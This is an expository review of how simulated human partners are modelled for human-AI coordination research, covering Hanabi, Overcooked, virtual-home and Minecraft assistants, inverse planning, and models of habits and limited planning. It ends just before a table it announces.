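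No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to pair people with agents trained on a level-k hierarchy. The closest is *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), which studied 241 Hanabi players. Each person played four games with each of two agents and rated them as teammates. The eight agents in the study included levels 1, 2 and 4 of off-belief learning, which received some of the highest ratings. The other-play agent received low ratings, although it had scored best with unrelated programs.

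Level 1 of off-belief learning interprets its partner's past moves as if a random player had made them, but unlike level 1 of a level-k model, it doesn't have to finish the game with that player. It therefore averages about 21 points with a copy of itself, while Cui and colleagues' level 1 averages about 4. The ratings also don't establish that people scored well with these agents, because the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating was only 0.20 when the random-move program was left out.

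Recorded games give a more direct comparison with people. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compared 425 games between people with games between off-belief agents at levels 1 to 5. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail if the player knew only what the hints literally stated. They then subtracted the share of plays that actually failed. The difference, a rough measure of how much players gain from unstated meanings, was 1.6 percentage points at level 1, 21.7 at level 5 and 26.2 for people.

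The detailed results don't support placing people one step beyond level 5. In the situations that people and agents both met often, people resembled level 2 about as closely as level 5. Most of the difference between people and the agents came from a kind of hint that no level had learned. In 193 cases, a player received a colour hint about one card and immediately played a different card that no hint had touched. Based on what the hints literally said, the chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. The players belonged to a community that teaches this convention, so beginners would not play this way. As models of experienced players, though, the agents are misspecified because they lack this hint, and adding depth did not fix that. It is unknown whether a level-k hierarchy would discover it.

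Fukushima and Puphal also measured what happens when an agent overestimates its partner's depth. Level-1 agents averaged 21.09 points when paired with each other, 21.37 with a level-2 partner and 19.33 with a level-5 partner. When a level-5 agent received a colour hint from another level-5 agent, it often played the card at once, and about 1% of these plays failed. When the hint came from a level-1 agent, 13.3% of such plays failed, because level 1 had not meant the hint as an instruction to play the card. The level-5 agent relies too much on its partner, as in the rely-or-hedge game, but here it overestimates the partner's depth of reasoning rather than its competence.

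A possible remedy is to estimate the partner's depth during play. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that agents built on language models coordinated worse when they reasoned to different depths, in tasks that included Overcooked. Its adaptive agent infers the depth of its partner, which was also a program, from earlier interactions and uses it to predict the partner's next move.

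### When people act on what everyone knows

Counting steps of reasoning may be the wrong way to describe some human coordination. Suppose two people should cooperate only if a price is high. Even if both know the price, each may doubt that the other knows it. Even if each knows that the other knows it, each may doubt that the other is aware of this. Perfectly reliable coordination requires common knowledge, which means that both know the price, both know that both know it, and so on without end. A public announcement creates common knowledge at once, without anyone working through the steps.

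*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) models people using a weaker version of this idea, called common p-belief. Two people have common p-belief that the price is high if each thinks this is at least p likely, each thinks it is at least p likely that they both think so, and so on. An algorithm finds the highest such p by starting with every possible situation and repeatedly discarding those where someone's confidence is lowest, until the remaining situations contradict what the player knows.

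In the "matched p-belief" model, a person tries to cooperate with probability p. This follows a pattern from many experiments, in which people choose an option about as often as it is likely to be best, instead of always choosing the most likely one.

The data came from a 2014 experiment about a butcher and a baker. Each could earn 1 unit by working alone. If they made hot dogs together, each could earn 1.1 when the price was high, but anyone who tried to make them without the other earned nothing. Participants always knew that the price was high, and the experiment varied what else they knew.

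| What the participant knew about the partner | Cooperation predicted by matched p-belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| The partner knew the price, but not that the participant knew it | 50% |
| The partner also knew that the participant knew the price, but not that the participant was aware of this | 50% |
| A loudspeaker had told everyone | 100% |

The model's main success is matching the middle rows, where people cooperated about equally often in the two conditions. A level-k model's predictions were too extreme because its players always take the option that looks better. A version with random variation came closer but did not predict equal cooperation in the middle conditions. The 25% in the top row is less impressive because it equals the assumed prior chance of a high price. Krafft and colleagues chose that value because it fitted better than 50%.

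The researchers then built an agent that best-responds to this model and scored it against the participants' recorded choices. Cooperation had a payoff of 1 if both players tried it, and the safe option had a payoff that the researchers varied between 0 and 1. A simple rival agent that cooperated whenever it knew the price was high did well when the safe payoff was low. Another rival, which cooperated only when it knew that both players knew the price was high, did well when the safe payoff was high. The agent with the cognitive model did well in both ranges.

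When the safe option paid almost as much as successful cooperation, the agent earned less than one that always played safe. This is probably because the model expects everyone to cooperate after a public announcement (bottom row of the table), so the agent relies on the person however good the safe option is. If 10% of people don't cooperate, relying on them earns 0.9 on average, so playing safe is better whenever it pays more than that.

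These recorded choices are real human decisions, unlike the Hanabi clone's, but the participants made them before the agent existed and could not react to it. Krafft and colleagues also assumed that people would have chosen the same way at every payoff. The original experiment found that payoffs had little effect, but people may well become more careful when they have almost nothing to gain from cooperating. The researchers had no separate test data, so they scored the agent on the same choices that had helped them select the model.

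## Building goal-directed partners for kitchen and household tasks

A helper in a home usually has to work out which of possibly hundreds of goals the person has, whereas both players in Hanabi know what they are trying to achieve. A simulated partner for household tasks therefore needs a goal that the helper can't see and a way of planning towards it.

### How the partner works

A complete partner of this kind would work as follows.

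1. At the start, draw a goal, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table.
2. Keep a belief about where each object is, and update it from whatever is in view.
3. Search for a plan that reaches the goal. A limited search gives imperfect plans, like those people make.
4. Take the first action of the plan, with some chance of taking a worse one.
5. Observe the helper's action and update a guess about which part of the work it is doing.
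6. Leave that part to the helper, and repeat from step 2.

Most of the simulated partners described below omit step 5. They react when a plate has moved, but they don't predict what the helper will do next.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Step 5 is also the helper's own problem, since it has to infer a goal from what someone does. Inverse planning solves it by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it in 2009 as a model of how people understand each other's actions. The probability of goal g after T steps is

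P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × Π exp(β Q_g(s_t, a_t)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s_t, a′)),

where the product runs over steps t = 1 to T and the sum over the actions a′ available at each step. P(g) is the probability of the goal before any action, and Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s for someone with that goal. Each factor in the product is the Boltzmann probability of one observed action.

Suppose a cook is equally likely to be making onion soup or a salad. Each step takes the cook towards either the onions or the lettuce, and a step towards the right ingredient is worth 1 more than a step towards the wrong one. Each step towards the onions then multiplies the helper's odds of soup by e^β, and each step towards the lettuce divides them by e^β. At β = 1, the helper assigns soup a probability of 0.73 after one step towards the onions and 0.95 after three, while at β = 3 it assigns 0.95 after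 one step.

Now suppose the cook actually chooses with β = 1, so 27% of steps go the wrong way. The helper starts fetching ingredients as soon as its belief in either dish reaches 0.9. The table shows the results when the task lasts long enough for the helper's belief to reach 0.9.

| β the helper assumes | Extra steps towards one ingredient needed | Average steps before helping | Helps with the wrong dish |
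|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.9 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10.7 | 0.7% |

A helper that assumes the cook is too rational acts on the cook's first step, even if that step was a slip. It is 95% confident but right only 73% of the time. If it assumes too little rationality, it is almost never wrong, but the cook may finish before it does anything.

Waiting helps only if the cook's slips are independent, as the formula assumes. If the cook wrongly believes that the onions are in the lettuce drawer, every step will be toward the lettuce. After three steps, even a helper with the correct β assigns a 95% probability to salad. Boltzmann choice also leaves out habits, which can mislead the helper in the same way.

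### Dividing the work in a kitchen

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built agents that use inverse planning to divide up the work in small kitchens based on Overcooked, where they can't communicate. To make a salad, for example, the agents chop a tomato and some lettuce, combine them on a plate in one of three possible orders, and deliver the salad.

In Bayesian Delegation, each agent considers every possible allocation of cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, there are four allocations, including two in which both cooks work on the same sub-task.

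1. Give each allocation a prior probability, which is higher if its sub-tasks can be finished quickly.
2. Multiply this by the Boltzmann probabilities of all the cooks' actions so far under that allocation.
3. Select the most likely allocation.
4. If it gives the cooks different sub-tasks, predict what the other cook would do if everyone else stood still, and best-respond to that, like a level-1 player. If they share a sub-task, plan for both as if one planner controlled them, and carry out one's own part.

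Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs of these agents took 35.3 steps on average. Pairs that had the same priors but never updated them took 37.6, and pairs that updated from uniform priors took 50.4. With two cooks, a sensible initial guess about what to do next helped more than updating did. Observing the other cooks mattered more in teams of three, which took 34.5 steps with updating and 41.3 without.

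The advantage of the better priors nearly disappeared with unfamiliar partners. Wang and colleagues paired each kind of agent with the other kinds, including one that always took whichever sub-task it could finish soonest. Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps and the version with uniform priors averaged 48.8, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

The cognitive model in this study is the helper's own reasoning, and no person played alongside it. The study had 45 people watch six scenes of two agents cooking and judge who was working on what. Bayesian Delegation's inferences matched these judgments better than the alternatives did, although Wang and colleagues had set β to 1.3 to fit the same judgments. This suggests that the model infers what agents are doing somewhat as people do, but people might still find it hard to cook with.

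Because these agents infer what others are doing, they could also serve as simulated partners. But an agent that has finished its part of a shared sub-task, such as passing the lettuce across a counter, can't recognise this and move on to the next job, which would need fixing first.

### A simulated person in a virtual home

In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) built a simulated partner for chores such as setting a table and putting away groceries. It follows steps 1 to 4 and replans after every action. It chooses each action with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and favours those that turn out well. The researchers decided against a clone of human play like Carroll and colleagues' because they expected it to be unreliable in long tasks where much of the home is out of sight. In a separate study, people rated the partner's behaviour about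 as realistic as that of human players.

The helper first watches the simulated partner complete a task once. It then joins the partner in a different apartment, where they have 250 steps to reach the same goal. Every helper is tested with this partner, and helpers that use reinforcement learning also train with it.

The most effective helpers were planners whose goal was inferred from the demonstration by a neural network. The network identified 96% of the elements of a typical goal, and 85% of the elements it predicted were correct. When a task combined two kinds of chore, these figures fell to 64% and 68%. On those tasks, the best helper sped up the work overall, but the success rate was 88.6%, compared with 95.4% when the simulated partner worked alone. A planner with a randomly chosen goal often undid the partner's work, and conflicts arose in 40% of its games.

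Twelve people then took the simulated partner's place in 90 trials with three helpers: a planner, a partly learned version, and the planner with random goals. *Watch-And-Help* reports that the helpers ranked in the same order as in simulation, although a helper with random goals is easy to rank correctly.

People and the simulated partner differed significantly only when the helper had random goals. When this helper kept moving things to the wrong place, people recognised the conflict and finished the rest of the task first, so they completed more tasks in time. The simulated partner kept competing over the same objects. Step 5 might have prevented this by letting the partner infer the helper's goal. Training with a partner that never gives way exaggerates the harm done by a wrong guess, which could make a helper too cautious.

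### Helping before the goal is clear

A real helper rarely gets to watch a full demonstration first. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removes the demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal while the partner works. The simulated partner is the same planner as before. The helper's inference has three parts.

- A neural network, trained on 6,000 simulated episodes of the partner working alone, proposes 20 goals.
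- For each goal, the helper runs the partner's planner to predict its next 15 steps.
- The helper discards a goal if the partner's latest action isn't in the predicted plan. When no goals are left, or after 15 steps, it draws 20 new ones.

This replaces the Boltzmann probabilities with a yes-or-no test, which penalizes slips more heavily. One unexpected action can eliminate the true goal until the network proposes it again. The repeated draws and the use of several predicted plans for the same goal reduce this problem.

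The helper then looks for a sub-goal that is worth helping with. Leaving aside a penalty for disturbing the home, the value of a sub-goal is

p × (steps the partner would need − steps the helper would need) − steps the helper would need,

where p is the share of the 20 predictions that include it, and the first bracket counts as 0 if the partner would be quicker. Suppose the partner would need 40 steps to fetch some plates and the helper would need 10. Fetching them has a value of 30p − 10, so it is worthwhile only if p is above one third. This lets the helper act while it is still uncertain. If it knows that someone needs plates but not which table they are for, it can hand them to the person.

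In simulation, this helper outperformed all the alternatives that didn't know the goal. But the same planner generated the training data, made the helper's predictions and controlled the test partner, so the helper's model of its partner was almost exactly right. This made a test with people especially important. Puig and colleagues ran 40 trials with ten people, who worked alone or with one of three helpers. The helpers ranked in the same order as in simulation, and the main helper's performance did not differ significantly between people and the planner (p = 0.40). This comparison used only ten tasks, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

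Later studies have used the same virtual home. In *GOMA* (2024), the simulated partner asks for help by naming part of its goal, and answers the assistant's questions. Twelve people also worked with the assistants and rated, among other things, whether they communicated more than necessary. *MindZero* (2026) trains a helper to infer goals as it watches, without annotated examples of people's mental states. It reuses NOPA's test tasks and NOPA's planner for choosing how to help, so the new part is the helper's reasoning about the person.

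### Using instructions as well as actions

People also say what they want, but often leave out details. After putting three plates on a table, someone may ask for "the forks and knives" without saying how many. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues built a helper that combines such requests with inverse planning (*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, 2024).

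The helper assumes that the person makes one joint plan for both of them, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions a few of the planned actions as an instruction. For each possible goal, the helper computes the joint plan, then multiplies the goal's prior probability by the probabilities of the person's actions and words under that plan. A language model estimates the probability of the words. Because the plan is shared, neither side has to reason about what the other thinks about them, unlike players in a level-k model.

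The helper has to leave its own actions out of this product. Suppose it stood still while watching because it didn't yet know the goal. Its inaction isn't evidence of what the person wants, but if it treated that inaction as part of the person's plan, it would conclude that the person probably wants something that requires no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave the helper a probability distribution over β in place of a fixed value, which makes the helper more cautious when a cook seems to make mistakes. In the cook example, if β is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the belief in soup is 0.84 after one step towards the onions. If the next step is towards the lettuce, the belief returns to 0.5, but the probability that β = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.81, because a cook with β = 3 would rarely change direction. Another step towards the onions then raises the belief in soup to only 0.77, compared with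 0.84 after the first step.

In a puzzle where the person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, the helper gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both the person's instruction and actions. The average was 0.55 when it used only the instruction and 0.31 when it used only the actions. In the virtual home, the corresponding figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. The pair took 1.68 times as many steps to finish the puzzles when the helper used only the actions, and 1.26 times as many when it used only the instruction.

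The cognitive model is again the helper's own reasoning, and the test partner was a program that followed a similar joint plan unless the helper was clearly doing something else. In the study, 100 people looked at puzzle scenes, judged what the person wanted and chose how the robot should help. The helper's choices correlated with their average choices at 0.96, which shows that it interprets requests much as people do. The participants did not work with the helper, so the study did not test how people would respond to its help. In these tests, the helper stopped updating its belief after the instruction, so it could not have learned from a correction.

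### Training an assistant to build houses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' helper considers every possible goal in turn, which isn't feasible in a large enough task. In *AssistanceZero*, the assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals.

The assistant therefore learns to infer the goal by practising with a simulated partner. A neural network takes as input what both players have done so far and predicts which block belongs at each location and what the partner will do next. A tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. The assistant learns what the simulated partner's actions reveal about the goal without ever computing the inverse-planning formula. If the simulated partner behaves differently from people, the assistant learns to draw the wrong conclusions from what people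 do.

Separating prediction from action made the assistant much more helpful. A standard reinforcement learning method had to learn both from the reward alone. Most of its early attempts to place blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. With the same simulated partner, the new assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the partner's building actions from 200 to 158.

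The study compared eight simulated partners. The table shows four of them, with people for comparison. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to a person's actual next action, so lower is better.

| Simulated partner | Cross-entropy | House complete after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner trained by reinforcement learning | 6.85 | 100% |
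| Clone of human play | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's actions worse than a uniform guess over the more than 20,000 possible actions, which would score about 10. It worked much faster than people and gave very low probabilities to many of their actions. The clone was the best at predicting single actions, but over a whole house its small errors accumulated and it fell behind.

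The combined model starts a tree search from the clone's probabilities and shifts them towards actions that make progress on the house. One parameter sets the size of the shift. In the settings the researchers tried, 65% to 82% of the house was complete after ten minutes. They chose a setting that predicted actions well and roughly matched people's pace. The clone had learned from only 18 building sessions by five people, so planning added much of the skill that it could not learn from the recordings.

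The combined models also produced the best assistants, as mentioned earlier, but six of the eight partners in that test were clones of the same five people or used such clones. This favours assistants trained with similar partners.

The researchers tested one of these assistants with 16 people. Each person built the same house alone, with this assistant, with one that imitated a human helper, and with an experienced human player. People needed significantly fewer building actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human player. They were particularly impressed that the assistant often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

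An assistant trained with a simulated partner thus helped real people. The study can't show how much of that help depended on the choice of simulated partner, because no participants worked with an assistant trained with the Boltzmann-rational model.

### How the wrong planning model distorts the goal

A helper with the wrong model of how people plan can explain their actions only by changing its estimate of what they want. In a grid-world example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a better one further away. A helper using a Boltzmann model assumes that the person considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse. Across several kinds of irrational behaviour in the paper, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself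 did. A helper with the correct model of a person's irrationality could still learn what they wanted.

No model of people will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know how much a small error matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for goals described by numbers, such as the position of a landing pad. Let θ* be the person's true goal and θ̂ the goal under which the helper's model best fits the person's actions. The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average of

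log(π_H(a | s) / π_S(a | s))

over the actions that the person takes. Here π_H is the person's policy and π_S is the helper's model of it, both for the true goal.

Hong and colleagues show that when actions vary continuously, θ̂ can be far from θ* however small D is. In their construction, a person with one particular goal strongly favours a few tiny ranges of actions, and all the recorded actions lie within those ranges. The two policies are almost identical on average but differ greatly on the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the person's bias would have to fall exactly where the data are.

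Their positive result needs an extra assumption. As θ changes, the log-probability of any action must follow a curve with a single peak that bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The average squared error then satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ 2D/c.

With plenty of data, the argument is short.

1. θ̂ fits the person's actions best, so it lies at the peak of the curve for the average log-probability. Because of the curvature, the fit at θ* is worse by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖².
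2. No model can fit the person's actions better on average than the person's own policy does. The fit at θ* falls short of that policy by D, so it falls short of the fit at θ̂ by at most D.
3. Therefore (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is at most D.

Suppose a person wants a plate at a certain point on the table but puts it down 10 cm to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The helper's model has the right standard deviation but assumes no bias, so it infers a point 10 cm too far left. Here D = 2 and c = 0.04, so the bound on the squared error is 100 cm², which equals the actual squared error.

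The assumption is easy to violate. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where moving up is the best action if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so the curve for that action has two peaks. The result also doesn't apply directly to a choice between soup and salad, because no dish lies between them.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee can be weak. For short-sighted people, the researchers bound D using the error in the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With five possible actions and a maximum reward of 3, mistaking a discount factor of 0.95 for 0.98 gives an upper bound of 900 on D, which is too high to be useful.

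Their experiments were more encouraging. In grid worlds and a landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world responds to their actions, or were still learning. The error in the inferred goal grew gradually with D, and small errors in the model did not cause sudden failures.

They also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. A clone trained on all ten players served as the true human policy. The helper at first modelled the human as a nearly perfect player, and its estimate of the pad's position improved as its model was changed in stages to resemble the clone. This supports the idea that better human models give better inferences, but the conditions were favourable because each change moved the model directly towards the clone. A designer who corrects one bias may leave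 another in place or make it worse.

A more accurate estimate of the goal doesn't always lead to better help. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments, a small error in the inferred reward can greatly change how well an agent performs. In others, the helper can choose an action useful for several goals. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. The robot can't tell which gem the person wants, so it unlocks the door that leads to both likely gems.

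## Giving a partner consistent habits and limited planning

Boltzmann rationality makes a simulated partner's mistakes independent of each other, so a cook that takes the long way round a counter is no more likely to do so the next time. A person who goes the long way once will probably do it again, out of habit or because they haven't noticed the shorter route. An agent can learn to expect a particular person's repeated mistakes, but not by training with a partner whose mistakes are independent.

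### A commuter with a habit

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who has taken the same route four days in a row, although another route is better. A Boltzmann model that knows the commuter's goal still confidently predicts the better route on the fifth day.

Suppose the commuter follows one of two policies. Policy A takes route A on 90% of days and route B on the rest, and policy B does the reverse. Policy B's return is 2 points higher. If people choose between policies by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the probability of policy A is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. Each day on route A then multiplies the odds of policy A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The last column of the table shows a model that applies the Boltzmann rule separately each morning to two routes whose values differ by 2.

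| Days in a row on route A | Belief in policy A | Chance of route A the next day | Chance of route A if daily choices are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Suppose an agent has to meet the commuter along the route. With the independent model, it waits on route B every day and misses a policy-A commuter nine days in ten. With the policy model, it moves to route A after seeing the commuter take that route once. It will sometimes move too soon, because a policy-B commuter also takes route A one day in ten. But if the commuter then takes route B for a day, the agent's belief in policy A returns to 0.12.

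### From two policies to all of them

The Boltzmann policy distribution extends this to every possible policy:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following π. To predict the next action, the model averages over policies, giving more weight to those that fit the person's earlier actions.

A game like Overcooked has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network. Its input is the current situation and a vector z of 1,000 random numbers, and its output is a probability for each action. As long as z stays the same, the network follows one policy, because the same numbers influence its choices in every situation. In a small test world where someone walks back and forth to an apple tree, they used only two numbers. One came to control which way the walker passed an obstacle on the way there, and the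 other which way on the return.

Training maximizes β times the average return plus the entropy of the distribution over policies, which measures how varied they are. In the commuter example, suppose β is 1, policy A's return is 0 and policy B's is 2. Always producing policy B scores 2, and producing each policy half the time scores 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. The maximum is 1.76 + 0.37 = 2.13, which comes from producing policy A 12% of the time.

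The entropy is easy to calculate for two policies but not for a network of this kind, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the first network's policies from policies drawn without regard to reward. The discriminator receives ten situations and the actions taken in them, and gives a high score if they seem to come from the first network. The average score estimates how far the first network has moved from the reward-free policies, and training subtracts it from the reward. If the first network produced the same good policy for every z, the discriminator could easily identify it and the penalty would be large.

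The reward-free policies also determine how consistent the simulated people are. Laidlaw and Dragan chose policies that mostly take a single action in each situation. The model predicted people less accurately when Laidlaw and Dragan allowed more random policies.

The designer creates a training partner by sampling z at the start of an episode and keeping it fixed until the end. Sampling a new z at every step would make the partner's mistakes independent again.

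The exponential makes habits that greatly reduce the return very rare. If policy A's return were 10 points lower instead of 2, its initial probability would be about 1 in 22,000, and the commuter would have to take route A five days in a row before policy A became the more likely explanation. An agent would almost never meet such a partner in training. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how an agent can fail when none of its training partners have a preference that lowers the return. In one version of Overcooked, tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup, and every partner in a pool trained with Strouse and colleagues' method cooked only onion soup. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent added onions and produced worthless mixtures.

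### Results in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy distribution on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people in three kitchens. Boltzmann rationality predicted people's next actions no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a behaviour clone, although the only human data it used were the earlier actions in the same game.

The result for Boltzmann rationality is partly due to pauses. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. Without them, Boltzmann rationality predicted people better, but still not as well as the other two models. A model with no information about the goal seemed to predict about as well as the policy distribution only when the pauses were included, because it mostly predicted that people would stand still.

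Situations that a player reached several times in one game give more direct evidence of habits. For each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan show one such situation in which the player kept taking the same poor action. The policy distribution came to predict that action, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a different one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such habits are.

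When paired with a cloned human proxy, agents trained with the policy distribution scored higher than agents trained with Boltzmann-rational partners in all three kitchens, but they did not always match agents trained with a clone.

Remembering the partner's earlier actions made little difference to an agent, although it should have helped the agent recognise the partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train. The test partner may also have been part of the reason. The proxy chose its actions from the current situation alone, and its designers had fitted it to many players at once, so it probably had weaker habits than any one person.

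No people played with these agents. Later evidence suggests that adapting to a partner can help when that partner is a person. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 participants played with an agent that infers its partner's strategy and with two agents trained by other methods. Teams scored significantly higher with the adaptive agent. The agents differed in other ways too, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from adapting.

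### Partners with a planning budget

An agent has to observe a partner's arbitrary habit before it can allow for that habit. Other mistakes repeat because a person doesn't plan far enough ahead, and a designer can predict some of these before the game begins. Reaction delays and perceptual limits, which Simmons and colleagues use, can also cause repeated mistakes.

Suppose a cook faces two choices equally often, and in each the better option is worth 2 points more. In the first choice, this advantage appears after one step, and in the second only after five. A cook who plans three steps ahead always gets the first choice right, but always gets the second wrong because the worse option looks better over those three steps. A Boltzmann model gives the same probability of success for both choices because the difference in value is the same. Since the cook is right half the time, the best-fitting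 β is 0, which describes someone who chooses at random.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, address this by estimating how much computation people put into a decision. Their model gives each group of people a probability distribution over budgets b, such as search depths, and predicts

P(a | s) = Σ p(b | group) π(a | s, b),

where π(a | s, b) is the probability that a planner with budget b chooses action a. The method needs a planner that can stop at any time and still give an answer. A search to depth 20 then also produces the answers for depths 1 to 19, so comparing all the budgets costs about as much as running the largest.

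In mazes, the model recovered the search depths of simulated walkers almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But the same kind of planner had generated the walkers' moves, so these results mainly show that the fitting method works.

The budget model's gains on human data were small. In a colour reference game, where the budget was the number of RSA steps, it identified the speaker's target 84.0% of the time when the researchers grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the Boltzmann version was more accurate, at 83.5% against 82.7%. In chess, the budget model predicted about 44.2% of moves, and a search model that varied a different parameter predicted between 43.6% and 43.8%.

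The estimated budgets were still informative, since they rose with chess players' ratings and with the time available. In the colour game, the least successful speakers appeared entirely literal, while better ones mixed literal and pragmatic choices. Jacob and colleagues did not train an agent with these models.

A designer who wants consistent partners would have to draw each partner's planning budget once and keep it for every move. The formula draws a new budget for each move, so a simulated partner could plan like an expert at one step and a beginner at the next. Suppose half of all players plan too shallowly to notice a trap, and the other half always avoid it. The chance that a partner falls into the trap three times in a row is one in eight if the budget is redrawn each time, and one in two if the partner keeps the same budget.

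### Why a fixed depth is not enough

The partner's planning depth should vary with the task, however. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people puzzles in which they had to collect all the gems on a grid without crossing their own path. Some puzzles needed no planning beyond the next gem, while others needed plans of up to eight gems. The researchers compared the first attempts of 65 people with eight planners that differed only in depth. For each group of puzzles, the planner with the smallest sufficient depth matched people best.

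People may look less far ahead in an unfamiliar game with an opponent. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 302 people playing board games, almost all new to them. A model that looked one move ahead predicted their choices better than one that looked about five moves ahead and used a more sophisticated evaluation of the board. Late in a game, versions that looked further ahead did about as well. Looking one move ahead is therefore a reasonable first guess for simulating newcomers, but these games were all competitive, and Collins and colleagues leave open how far people look ahead when they cooperate.

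Resource-rational models can explain why a partner's planning depth changes between tasks. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores a way of planning by its expected reward minus a penalty for computation. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 points for each step of planning, and the first three steps add 3, 1 and 0.2 points of expected reward. The partner plans two steps ahead. If all the rewards triple, the third step adds 0.6 points and becomes worthwhile. A designer can fit the penalty in one task and use it to predict planning depth in another, but only if the penalty stays the same.

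There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of planning. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2020) models a person as maximizing a quantity that accounts for this effort, and people's reaction times in two experiments were consistent with the model's predictions.

### Reliability that depends on the situation

A person may be skilled at one part of a task and clumsy at another. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so that the probability of a course of action is proportional to exp(Σ β(s) r(s)), where the sum runs over the situations s that the course of action passes through and r(s) is the reward in each. Because β has meaning only relative to the size of the rewards, a designer who doesn't know the goal can't separate skill from preference by observing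 one person's actions. Lerner's solution is to compare several people who share a goal. Lerner planned experiments with human data but did not run them.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use a different formula. Person i has an expertise ρ between 0 and 1 in each situation and chooses action a with probability

ρ(s, i) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ(s, i))/N,

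where π* is the best policy and N is the number of actions. The expertise depends on which skills the situation requires and how much of each the person has. In Overcooked, which has six actions, a cook with ρ = 0.9 at the pot takes the best action there 92% of the time. If the same cook has ρ = 0.4 in a crowded corridor, the figure is 50%.

Beliaev and colleagues developed a method for learning a good policy from demonstrators of mixed ability. It did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 tests, which used simulated demonstrators in grid worlds and recordings of people controlling robots and playing chess endgames.

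Both formulas describe where a person makes mistakes, but the mistakes are still independent of each other. The cook often makes mistakes in the corridor, and makes a different one each time, so an agent could learn to avoid the corridor but not to predict which way the cook will turn.

### Choosing the limits from human data

A designer can combine these methods to set a partner's limits as follows.

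1. Record people doing the task, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Choose a range of candidate limits, such as depths from 1 to 8. In every situation that people faced, run the partner many times with each limit to estimate its action probabilities.
3. For each person, multiply the probabilities of all their recorded actions under one limit, then repeat for the others. This keeps the limit constant within a person.
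4. Estimate how common each limit is across people, and draw partners in those proportions.
5. Let the partners do whole tasks, and compare their pace and success with those of the people set aside.
6. Compare how often partners and people repeat the same mistake.

The house-building study shows why step 5 matters. In *AssistanceZero*, one parameter sets how closely the simulated builder follows the clone of human play. The table gives the results for three values of that parameter.

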